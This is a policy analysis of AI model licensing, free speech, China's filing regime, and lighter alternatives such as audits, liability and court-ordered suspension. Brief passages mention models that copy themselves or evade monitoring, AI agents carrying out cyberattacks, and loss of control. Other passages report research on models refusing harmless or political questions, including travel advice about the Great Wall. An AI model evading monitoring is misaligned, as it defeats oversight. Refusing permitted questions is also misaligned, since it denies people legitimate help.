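A company's name, address, owners, compute use and scores on a specified test are facts, but a statement that its model creates an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is a disputed judgment. Courts have blocked mandatory cancer warnings about acrylamide, which forms in some fried and baked food, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because experts disagreed about the risk. The FRONTIER Act's duty to publish risk assessments therefore looks more vulnerable to legal challenge than its register. It is still much less vulnerable than the reports in *NetChoice*, because it concerns deaths and damage rather than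 which ideas are harmful.

Registration can also be a prior restraint if a speaker must register before speaking. Texas once required union organizers to obtain a card before asking workers to join. Officials had to issue the card to anyone who applied properly, but in *Thomas v. Collins* (1945) the Supreme Court still overturned the punishment of a union president who gave a speech without one. Courts are more lenient when the product works as a tool. In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a registration requirement for a company whose software told customers when to buy and sell, because customers were supposed to follow its signals automatically.

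The FRONTIER Act forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model without a current filing, so an unregistered developer might try to rely on the Texas case. The developer would probably lose, because a billion-dollar company selling access to software is very different from a man addressing a rally. Congress could remove most of the doubt by fining developers that file late instead of blocking their releases.

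## Which review criteria amount to control of content

Licensing is censorship if the law lets officials refuse a model because they dislike its opinions, even if the procedure includes deadlines, written reasons and appeals. If officials could consider only how well the developer guards the weights, they would not be controlling content, even under a much clumsier procedure. The table lists eight possible criteria, from least to most related to content.

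| Criterion | What the reviewer checks | How the harm happens | Control of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of the weights | Who can copy them, and whether anyone would notice | A thief takes the model | None |
| Ability to act autonomously | Whether the model can copy itself or evade monitoring | The model acts | None |
| Cyberattack ability | Whether the model can break into a test network | The model acts, or someone runs code it wrote | Little |
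| Instructions for weapons | Whether answers give a novice substantial help | A reader makes something | Considerable, but neutral between opinions |
| Harm to minors | How the model talks to children about matters such as suicide | A young reader is influenced | Varies with the wording |
| Falsehood | Whether answers match accepted facts | A reader believes something untrue | High |
| Political bias | Whether the model treats both sides alike | A reader's politics change | Very high |
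| Disfavored opinions | Whether the model criticizes people or ideas the government protects | A reader agrees with the criticism | Complete |

### Where ability ends and speech begins

To classify a criterion, we can ask whether the harm it targets would still happen if nobody read the model's answers. The payroll break-in in the earlier example would still happen, so a rule against it concerns what the model can do. A model that favours one party does harm, if any, only by changing what people think, so a rule against such bias concerns what the model says.

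Instructions for weapons are the hard case because a rule against them restricts text in order to prevent physical harm. A recipe for a nerve agent does nothing until someone follows it, and a reviewer has to read the answer to tell whether it breaks the rule, which makes the rule content-based in legal terms. But the poison is what kills the victims, not an idea, and the rule applies equally to people of any political view. Courts are harshest on rules that favour one side of a debate, and a rule about weapons doesn't have to do that.

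Whether a review criterion amounts to control of content depends largely on its wording. A ban on discussing nerve agents would stop a student from learning how the cult Aum Shinrikyo came to release sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but a ban on models that substantially raise a novice's chance of making sarin would not. It is much harder to test what a model enables a novice to do than what it will discuss, so reviewers will be tempted to use a list of forbidden questions instead. They will then be reviewing content, even if the statute restricts only ability.

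A licensing body can also restrict what a model says because of what it is able to do. Suppose a model can design a dangerous pathogen, and the body will approve it only if it refuses such requests. A crude filter would also block questions from people working on vaccines. A licensing law could limit this by requiring reviewers to measure how many harmless questions each filter blocks and to accept the narrowest filter that works.

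### Children, falsehoods and political balance

California's new law on companion chatbots, known as Adam's Law, aims to protect children by regulating both how chatbots are designed and what they say. It creates no license, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a minor to commit suicide or use drugs. They must also stop it from claiming to be human, encouraging the minor to hide the conversations, or using "excessive praise or flattery". The default settings limit a minor to two hours a day and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations.

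FIRE objects to all of these rules, including the time limits, citing *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The objection is strong against the rule on flattery, since two reviewers could easily disagree about how much praise is excessive. It is weaker against the time limits, which apply whatever the chatbot says, and against the rule on encouraging suicide, which covers a narrow kind of speech with an obvious danger. FIRE also points out that operators must either rely on age checks or give adults the children's version.

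Falsehood is a poor review criterion because it can require a licensing body to rule on disputed facts. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat statements as unprotected merely because they are false. A licensing body could easily check a model's arithmetic, but in 2020 it would have had more trouble judging an answer about the origin of Covid-19. Many officials then dismissed the laboratory-leak theory, which some US agencies later came to favour.

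Reviewers can test for political bias with pairs of prompts, for example by asking for a poem praising a Democrat and then one praising a Republican. This is a decent way to find inconsistency, but someone still has to decide which questions deserve a balanced answer. A model could be neutral about tax rates, whether vaccines work, or who won an election, and an official who chooses which of these topics call for neutrality has a good deal of control over what the model tells people.

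### China's filing system

China openly includes political content in its review. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which AGORA provides in English translation, took effect on 15 August 2023. Providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and must not generate content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. The same article of the rules also covers terrorism, obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information.

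The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a university that builds a model for its own research doesn't have to file. An early draft would have made every public provider apply for a security assessment, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final version requires an assessment and a filing only from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". That phrase is vague, but it would be hard to argue that it excludes a chatbot that anyone can ask about politics.

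A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed only has to register the app with a local office. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the national filing and 955 apps or functions had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). National filings had stood at 748 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). New filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in 2026. These figures count services, not models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

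A provider must complete "filing" before opening its service to the public. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe this requirement as government approval. Despite its name, filing is therefore much closer to pre-release approval than to the FRONTIER Act's form for names and addresses. If a provider refuses to correct violations, officials can order it to suspend its service. They can also have foreign services blocked.

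A national standard in force since 1 November 2025 explains how to assess a service. It is formally a recommendation, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026) translates the standard.

| Part of the assessment | Minimum size | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, checked by hand | 96% acceptable |
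| Keyword library | 10,000 terms, updated weekly | No pass rate |
| General test questions | 2,000 in the bank, 1,000 used in the test | 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model must refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 used | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model must not refuse | 500 in the bank, 300 used | At most 5% refused |

With samples of the minimum size, a model could give up to 100 unacceptable answers to the 1,000 general questions and still pass, as long as it answered at most 15 of the 300 questions it must refuse.

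An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism and "harming the national image", but also terrorism and pornography. The other 23 concern discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None deals specifically with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which an American reviewer would put near the top of the list.

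Providers must test the political risks more thoroughly than most others. Each political risk needs at least 200 terms in the keyword library and at least 50 general test questions, compared with 20 for a risk such as copyright infringement.

A model also can't pass by staying silent about politics. The questions it must not refuse cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and its answers must not harm the national image. The reviewers therefore influence what the model says as well as what it leaves out. Even the rule on accuracy calls for providers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Because censors shape mainstream perception in China, that standard is a poor check on the government.

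Supervision continues after launch. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, officials took action against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million items of illegal information, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. Pan and Xu cite a Carnegie Endowment account of special teams that audited models, focusing heavily on politically sensitive questions.

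### How much the Chinese rules change the answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, repeating each question up to 100 times at a given setting. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five refused between 0 and 2.8 percent. Some answers were worse than refusals, such as one Chinese model's description of Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. DeepSeek's model refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

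Training on already censored Chinese text could explain part of the gap. But the Chinese models also refused more often than the others when the questions were in English, and the gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM tested, which had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models, dates from before the 2023 rules took effect, but it is only one model and its academic origins might also explain why it refused less. These results suggest that the rules matter, though Pan and Xu stress that their study does not prove it. The models date from 2023 and 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the standard now in force.

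It is also unclear how closely companies follow that standard. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) doubts that companies rushing out new models will pay full attention to it. In December 2026 China's Ministry of Public Security reported that most of the operators it had inspected concentrated their security resources on reducing inappropriate answers, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems* (2026). More than 200 services had failed to implement the national cybersecurity scheme. The ministry did not say that the filing rules caused this, but a company whose approval depends heavily on its model's answers has good reason to put its security resources into controlling them.

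### The "woke AI" order and the FTC

American officials have also used powers other than licensing to try to influence the politics of AI models. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers of these models may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

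The neutrality requirement is lopsided because the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma and gives no conservative example. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. People disagree about both in good faith, so a reviewer who followed the order closely would be judging opinions.

The order's reach is limited, however. Trump wrote that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how private models work, and the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying policies. Sellers must provide documents such as a system card and a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the results of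 tests with paired political prompts, and for details of any changes the developer made to comply with state or foreign government rules. If the seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract.

Hickok (2026) criticizes the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves. Self-evaluation is a weaker way to find bias, but it also gives officials less control over a model's answers. A developer can sell the government a version with different instructions and leave the public version unchanged. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) that the government could not make groups adopt its views as a condition of funding. A requirement that applied to the public version would be much harder to defend.

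The Federal Trade Commission's proposal goes further because it covers publicly available models. Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company could be deceiving consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to obey a state law. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* explains that this extends the law on deception from what a company claims about its product to how it designs the model. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 to publish the proposal and took comments until 31 July. It singled out Colorado's AI law, which was originally meant to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring.

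A company could avoid most of the risk by being open about its aims. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes that the proposal emphasizes disclosure instead of banning steering outright, so a chatbot that advertises itself as progressive or conservative should be fairly safe. The proposal is harder to apply to a company that sincerely calls its model accurate. To show that its answers were distorted, the FTC would have to say what the undistorted answers are, and on a question such as why some groups earn less than others, that would mean choosing a side.

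### Broadcast licenses as leverage

Congress created a commission in 1927 to allocate radio frequencies because American stations were interfering with each other's broadcasts. The law denied the commission any power of censorship but also told it to grant licenses in the public interest. Four years later, the commission refused to renew the license of KGEF, a Los Angeles station, because of the preacher Robert Shuler's on-air attacks on judges, Catholics and Jews. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 1932, a year after *Near v. Minnesota* had protected a newspaper that published similar attacks.

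The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which took over broadcast licensing in 1934, later required stations to cover controversial issues fairly. The Supreme Court upheld this "fairness doctrine" in *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), mainly because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. In the 1960s Democratic operatives used complaints under the doctrine to harass conservative stations. In 1972 President Nixon talked privately about making trouble for *The Washington Post* when its television licenses came up for renewal. Barthold thinks the scarcity argument was wrong from the start and has weakened since. It hardly applies to AI models, because one model does not prevent another from running.

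The FCC abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987 but kept its leverage over broadcasters. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, attacked the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's remarks about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said, and he suggested that stations could face consequences over their licenses. Within hours Nexstar, a station owner that needed the FCC's approval for a $6.2 billion merger, said it would stop showing Kimmel's program, and ABC suspended it. Kimmel returned six days later. Carr denied that government pressure had caused the suspension and pointed to Kimmel's ratings. The FCC issued no order, so there was no decision for a court to overturn.

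### Whether licensing would drift towards content

Many opponents think that any power to approve AI models will become a power over what the models say. Barthold compares a government-controlled model to the Soviet library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where new histories replace old books, but argues that officials could change a model faster and more quietly. The Center for American Progress, which is far from libertarian, has the same fear about the Trump administration's secret framework.

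It would be technically easy for safety review to drift into control of political content. Chinese officials testing for subversion and American evaluators testing for help with nerve agents can use much the same method. They write hostile questions, count the refusals and set a pass rate. The Chinese minimums for adding a political category are 50 general test questions, 20 questions the model must refuse and 200 keywords. The word "safety" can also cover both purposes. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* notes that a Chinese draft standard used it for protecting people from physical harm and also for censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

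Supporters of licensing can argue that Congress could keep safety review from becoming control of content by giving reviewers a closed list of dangers, forbidding them to consider opinions, making them publish their reasons and letting courts overturn their decisions. The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and court review for any restriction on a model, and possibly a way for Congress to override the restriction.

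China is weaker evidence than it first appears that a system for preventing cyberattacks would drift into censorship. The political criteria were in the 2023 rules from the beginning and extended existing internet controls. A Chinese provider also has no realistic prospect of getting a court to overturn a refusal on free-speech grounds, so the example can't show whether court review would work in the United States.

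The FTC's proposal is better evidence. Congress banned "unfair or deceptive" business practices in 1938, and the wording was broad enough for the commission to try to apply it to a chatbot's politics. A closed list would make this much harder. If a statute let reviewers refuse a model only for substantial help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, an official could not plausibly use it to refuse a model for a left-wing answer about hiring. The procurement order is less relevant to the wording of a license, since agencies can set conditions on what they buy without one, but it does show that officials already want this kind of influence.

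Broadcasting is the hardest example for supporters of licensing, because the law explicitly banned censorship and station owners could go to court. The ban failed in 1931 largely because Congress had paired it with a "public interest" standard that could cover almost anything. A closed list of criteria would fix that, but it would do less about a threat like Carr's, which needs no formal decision. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may not coerce companies into suppressing other people's views, so a broadcaster would have had grounds to sue. But a company that needs the agency's approval for something else will usually prefer to give in.

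AI developers would be more exposed to pressure than broadcasters, whose licenses last up to eight years, because they would need approval far more often. Some would still fight, as Anthropic did when it sued the Pentagon. Anthropic won in August 2026, but that was about six months after the administration began its campaign against the company, long enough for competitors to release several models.

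Closed criteria and court review therefore protect well against an open refusal to license a model, but rather poorly against a private request to change its answers. Congress could require reviewers to record and later publish every request to change a model's answers, including requests made by phone. It could also let users sue, since they depend less on the regulator's goodwill than the developer does. An outside group could ask the model the same political questions before and after the review. If the answers changed in ways that none of the listed dangers explained, journalists and courts would know which changes to investigate.

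Most of these measures would fail if the review criteria were secret. Reviewers can keep their exact questions secret and still publish the categories and the number of questions in each, as China does for its political tests. The August framework is unpublished, so outsiders can't check whether American officials ask about anything besides hacking.

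## Effects on competition and open models, and lighter alternatives

A licensing body that never looks at a model's opinions can still do economic damage. Getting a license takes money and time, and established companies can spare both more easily than newcomers. The conservative newsletter amuse on X argues that a company with $5 billion in revenue can keep a scarce assessor on retainer and wait out a delay, while a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better model can't.

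Suppose a review costs the developer $5 million and takes two months. A company with $20 billion of annual revenue can easily pay that and keep selling its previous model during the review. A newcomer that has raised $100 million and spends $10 million a month uses up a quarter of its money before it sells anything.

Some of the largest developers support regulation, which makes critics suspicious. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's new audit law as one of the country's strongest, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). An established company may back a rule to keep rivals out, to avoid a worse rule, or because it believes the danger is real, so its support is weak evidence for or against the rule.

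High thresholds address much of the objection. The newsletter concedes that the FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would apply only to very large developers. Few models exceed 10^26 operations today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq. But exempting small developers carries a safety risk. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future.

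Making reviews cheaper would often be better than skipping them. The newsletter suggests publishing assessors' waiting times, giving written reasons for rejections and letting developers take valid evidence from one assessor to another. A government could also test small developers' models for free.

### Evidence from drugs, devices and banks

Research on other licensed industries supports part of the economic objection. In 1990 the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation reduced innovation mainly at smaller American drug companies. The largest companies' research also suffered, but they gained sales as competition weakened. In 2017 Ariel Stern found that the first company to bring out a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer for approval than the next company with a similar one, and that small companies were less likely to go first.

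An industry can lack new competitors for reasons other than regulation, as banking shows. American officials approved more than 100 new banks in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis and almost none for several years after it. Federal Reserve economists Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich estimated that at least three-quarters of the fall would have happened without any new regulation, largely because low interest rates made new banks unprofitable.

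Delay can also lead to deaths. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new medicines reached British patients well before American ones, and estimated that one of them, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then found that practolol could damage patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, so the delay had also protected American patients from harm. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

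In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers, in return for deadlines on its reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. An AI licensing body would be wise to hire enough reviewers before it accepts deadlines.

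These results apply only partly to AI. A drug might have 12 years of patent protection left when it goes on sale, so a two-month delay uses up little more than 1 percent of that time. If competitors overtake a frontier model after six months, the same delay uses up a third of its developer's lead. Customers usually lose less, because they can keep using the older model.

None of these studies involves a product that could kill millions of people, so they are better evidence about the costs of delay than about its benefits. If the risk is catastrophic, delay may be the purpose of the rule. Suppose a month's wait costs the public $5 billion in lost benefits but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $10 trillion of damage. The expected saving is $10 billion, twice the cost. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected saving falls to $1 billion, which is less than the cost. Nobody can currently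 estimate that chance to within a factor of ten.

### Why open-weight developers have the most to lose

A regulator can accept a somewhat risky hosted model because its developer can still repair or withdraw it. An open-weight developer can't do either after release, so reviewers might refuse its model while approving a hosted one with the same abilities.

That difference in treatment reflects a real difference in risk, but refusals would also deprive people of useful models. Hospitals can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to an AI company, and small businesses can build products on it without depending on OpenAI or Google. These models also give customers an alternative when a hosted service raises its prices. Many open-weight developers give their models away, so they have no sales to cover the cost of a review.

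The dispute over SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, shows how hard it is to write one rule for both open and closed models. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* reports that critics feared the bill would crush the open-source AI community. They worried in part about its requirement that developers be able to shut down their models. The bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, amended it to cover only copies under the developer's control. Developers of open models could then have complied, but the requirement would not have applied to copies that others had downloaded.

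In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights and recommended monitoring the risks instead. Models have become far more capable since then, so the finding is out of date. But the agency rightly asked how much danger a release would add beyond what people can already do with other models and ordinary sources.

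Refusing to approve an American model does little for safety and mostly hurts its developer if a foreign laboratory has already published a comparable one. The first release of a model with no available equivalent matters a great deal, so a reasonable rule would require approval only for open-weight models that go well beyond existing ones in a listed dangerous ability.

### Why supporters want permission first

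The usual alternative to licensing is liability, under which people harmed by a model can sue its developer. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without making them wait for approval. It works fairly well when the victims can identify the cause and the company can pay.

Liability works badly for a catastrophe because a company can lose no more than it owns, and no payment can compensate people who have died. Suppose a developer worth $200 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the developer's expected payout is at most $200 million. A $1 billion safety measure that removed the risk would be well worth it for the public, but it would cost shareholders more than it saved them.

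The Fox News opinion article *AI raises the stakes for national security* (2026) supports federal testing. It argues that only the federal government has the expertise and classified systems to prevent the worst risks, so states acting alone often have to rely on liability.

Compulsory insurance would help, although insurers couldn't cover trillions of dollars either. The law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal goes further. If a model caused modest harm in a way that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay while it still had money and the victims were still alive to sue. But juries would have to quantify the risk, which is the same difficult judgment a licensing body would face.

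In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The case may show how far existing law reaches. Because OpenAI is large enough to pay, the lawsuit is a good test of liability for moderate harm, but not for a catastrophe.

### Disclosure and audits in three states

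After the veto of SB 1047, state legislators moved away from liability towards transparency, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, and it would have made liability clearer. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, was a compromise without those provisions, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

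New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows SB 53 closely. Illinois's SB 315 does too but adds yearly audits. All three laws apply their heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also exempts universities doing research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
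|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Official approval before release | No | No | No |

These laws turn some voluntary promises into duties. A large developer must write down how it handles catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it for not doing what it wrote. AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53, arguing that the state should first collect evidence because acting too early could lock in bad policies and waiting too long could leave people exposed.

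SB 53's weakness is that a developer can write an undemanding framework and follow it. The law also sets a high bar for incident reports, according to CalMatters, so some of the recent AI break-ins may not have qualified because nobody was hurt. Before passing the bill, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed assessments of internal models from the public disclosures, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

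Illinois goes further by requiring an independent auditor to examine model risks and safeguards each year. The company must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the report and give state officials the full report on request. But a yearly audit could miss models that a company releases and replaces between audits.

### Suspending a dangerous model

Even without a licensing system, a court can stop a model if someone brings a case. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing from the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same length of time. Such an order suits a hosted model whose developer won't act, but the government needs a legal ground for the case. Without a statute on dangerous models, it might have to rely on an awkward claim such as public nuisance. Anthropic's draft bill would provide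 a clearer ground and leave the decision to a judge.

California's recommendations of November 2026 would let officials order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The developer could ask a court to block the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

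The rest of the plan is much stronger than SB 53:

- **Standards:** Large developers would have to meet minimum safety and security rules set by the state.
- **Evaluators:** State-licensed organizations would test models throughout their development and give officials unredacted findings.
- **Incidents:** The usual deadline for reporting would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.
- **Self-improvement:** The state could cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, as Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) explains.

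Companies would have to report every quarter how much computing they devote to automated AI research, according to Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers charity 80,000 Hours who supports the plan. They would also have to prove that they comply with the rules. If a company couldn't, a court could make proof a condition of any further development. That condition would be very close to a license, but it would apply only to companies that had already failed to prove compliance.

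The plan would still do little about published weights. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that the plan's drafters acknowledged that models already running on independent servers are hard to disable.

None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Wiblin notes that an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. Legislators could act faster with a two-thirds vote or in a special session. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has backed the standards, independent checks, incident reports and shutdown power, but didn't mention the cap on self-improvement when he welcomed the plan. Wiblin expects lawsuits over free speech, due process and California's power to regulate beyond its borders.

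### Making society harder to harm

All of these rules apply to the developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that governments should put much more effort into resilience, which means making society better able to withstand misuse and accidents. They call resilience the most neglected defence and write that it "must become central". Alignment, which means making models pursue the goals their developers intend, would be only one part of a wider set of protections.

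Their main reason is that they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A license can't stop a criminal from using a stolen model or one that a foreign laboratory has published. But a hospital that has repaired its software and keeps working backups is safer whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, no matter who or what designed them.

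Resilience also helps with dangers that reviewers miss. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) argues that tests before release are limited in how well they can predict harm, because harm also depends on how widely people use a model and on the society around it. It proposes assessing a country's vulnerability and resilience as well as the model.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide valuable time, but they object to protecting the status quo for its own sake, and give resistance to self-driving cars as an example. When slow clinical trials hold back new medicines, they want to ask how to make the trials faster, a question that should also be asked about safety reviews.

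The argument depends a good deal on how fast AI improves. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also report that when AI agents attempted open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but that finding concerned well-specified tasks, so the two results are compatible. If progress speeds up sharply, though, hospitals and water companies may not adapt in time, and some defences, such as vaccine factories, take years to build.

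In the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. That is a decent argument against banning advanced AI, but a weaker one against a short review. A review could even support resilience if it gave defenders early access to a model that is good at hacking, so they could fix their systems before attackers could use the model.

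### How the options compare

| Option | Can it stop a release? | Speed | Burden on small developers | Burden on speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published disclosure | No | Public has the report by release | Low | Low for facts, higher for disputed opinions |
| Yearly audit | No | May find a flaw months late | High without an exemption | Low if limited to safety |
| Liability | No, though it may deter one | Often takes years | Low until a lawsuit, then possibly ruinous | Moderate, since fear of lawsuits can make models refuse lawful questions |
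| Court-ordered suspension | Yes, if officials learn of the danger first | Hours or days | Low for most, severe for a company under an order | Limited to one model, after a judge has seen evidence |
| Official emergency order | Yes, if officials learn of the danger first | Immediate | The same | Higher, because the judge comes later |
| Pre-release approval | Yes | Before release, after weeks or months | High without an exemption | Highest, because safe models must wait too |
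| Resilience | No | Months or years | Very low | Very low |

Mandatory testing combined with a power to suspend comes closest to achieving what a license would, with less burden. For a hosted model, it may be enough. For an open-weight model, the law would also have to require notice before publication, so that the government could seek a court order while it would still help.

### Why a workable lighter rule matters in court

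Strict scrutiny requires the government to use the least restrictive means, so a court can strike down a licensing requirement if a lighter rule would be effective, even if everyone agrees that the danger is serious.

*United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group* (2000) shows how this works. Imperfect scrambling let children glimpse sexually explicit cable channels, so Congress required cable companies to block the signal completely or show the programs only late at night. The same law also let any household ask for free blocking, but fewer than 1 percent had done so. The Supreme Court still struck down the broader rule, 5–4, because the government hadn't proved that household blocking would fail if companies advertised it properly.

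A developer challenging a license for a hosted model could similarly point to testing and suspension. The government would have to prove that these would not protect the public well enough. It could reasonably argue that even a few days of access to a model that helps design a pathogen is too much. That argument would be much weaker for a model whose main danger is moderate financial fraud.

The government would find it easier to defend a license for open-weight models, since suspension doesn't work once the weights are published. But the developer could answer that a notice period of, say, 30 days before release would give officials time to seek a court order. To justify a full approval requirement, the government would have to show why this would not be enough.

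Lighter alternatives matter less under intermediate scrutiny than under strict scrutiny. When the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law, it rejected the argument that Congress should have chosen a milder measure, such as requiring disclosure.

Under either standard, a legislature can decide better with evidence of what lighter rules can and can't do. The Hugging Face break-in happened while SB 53 was in force, which is some evidence that disclosure alone is too weak. California had neither mandatory testing nor a power to suspend, so the break-in is not evidence against a rule that combines them. Illinois's audits don't begin until 2028, so Congress will have no results from them if it acts before then.
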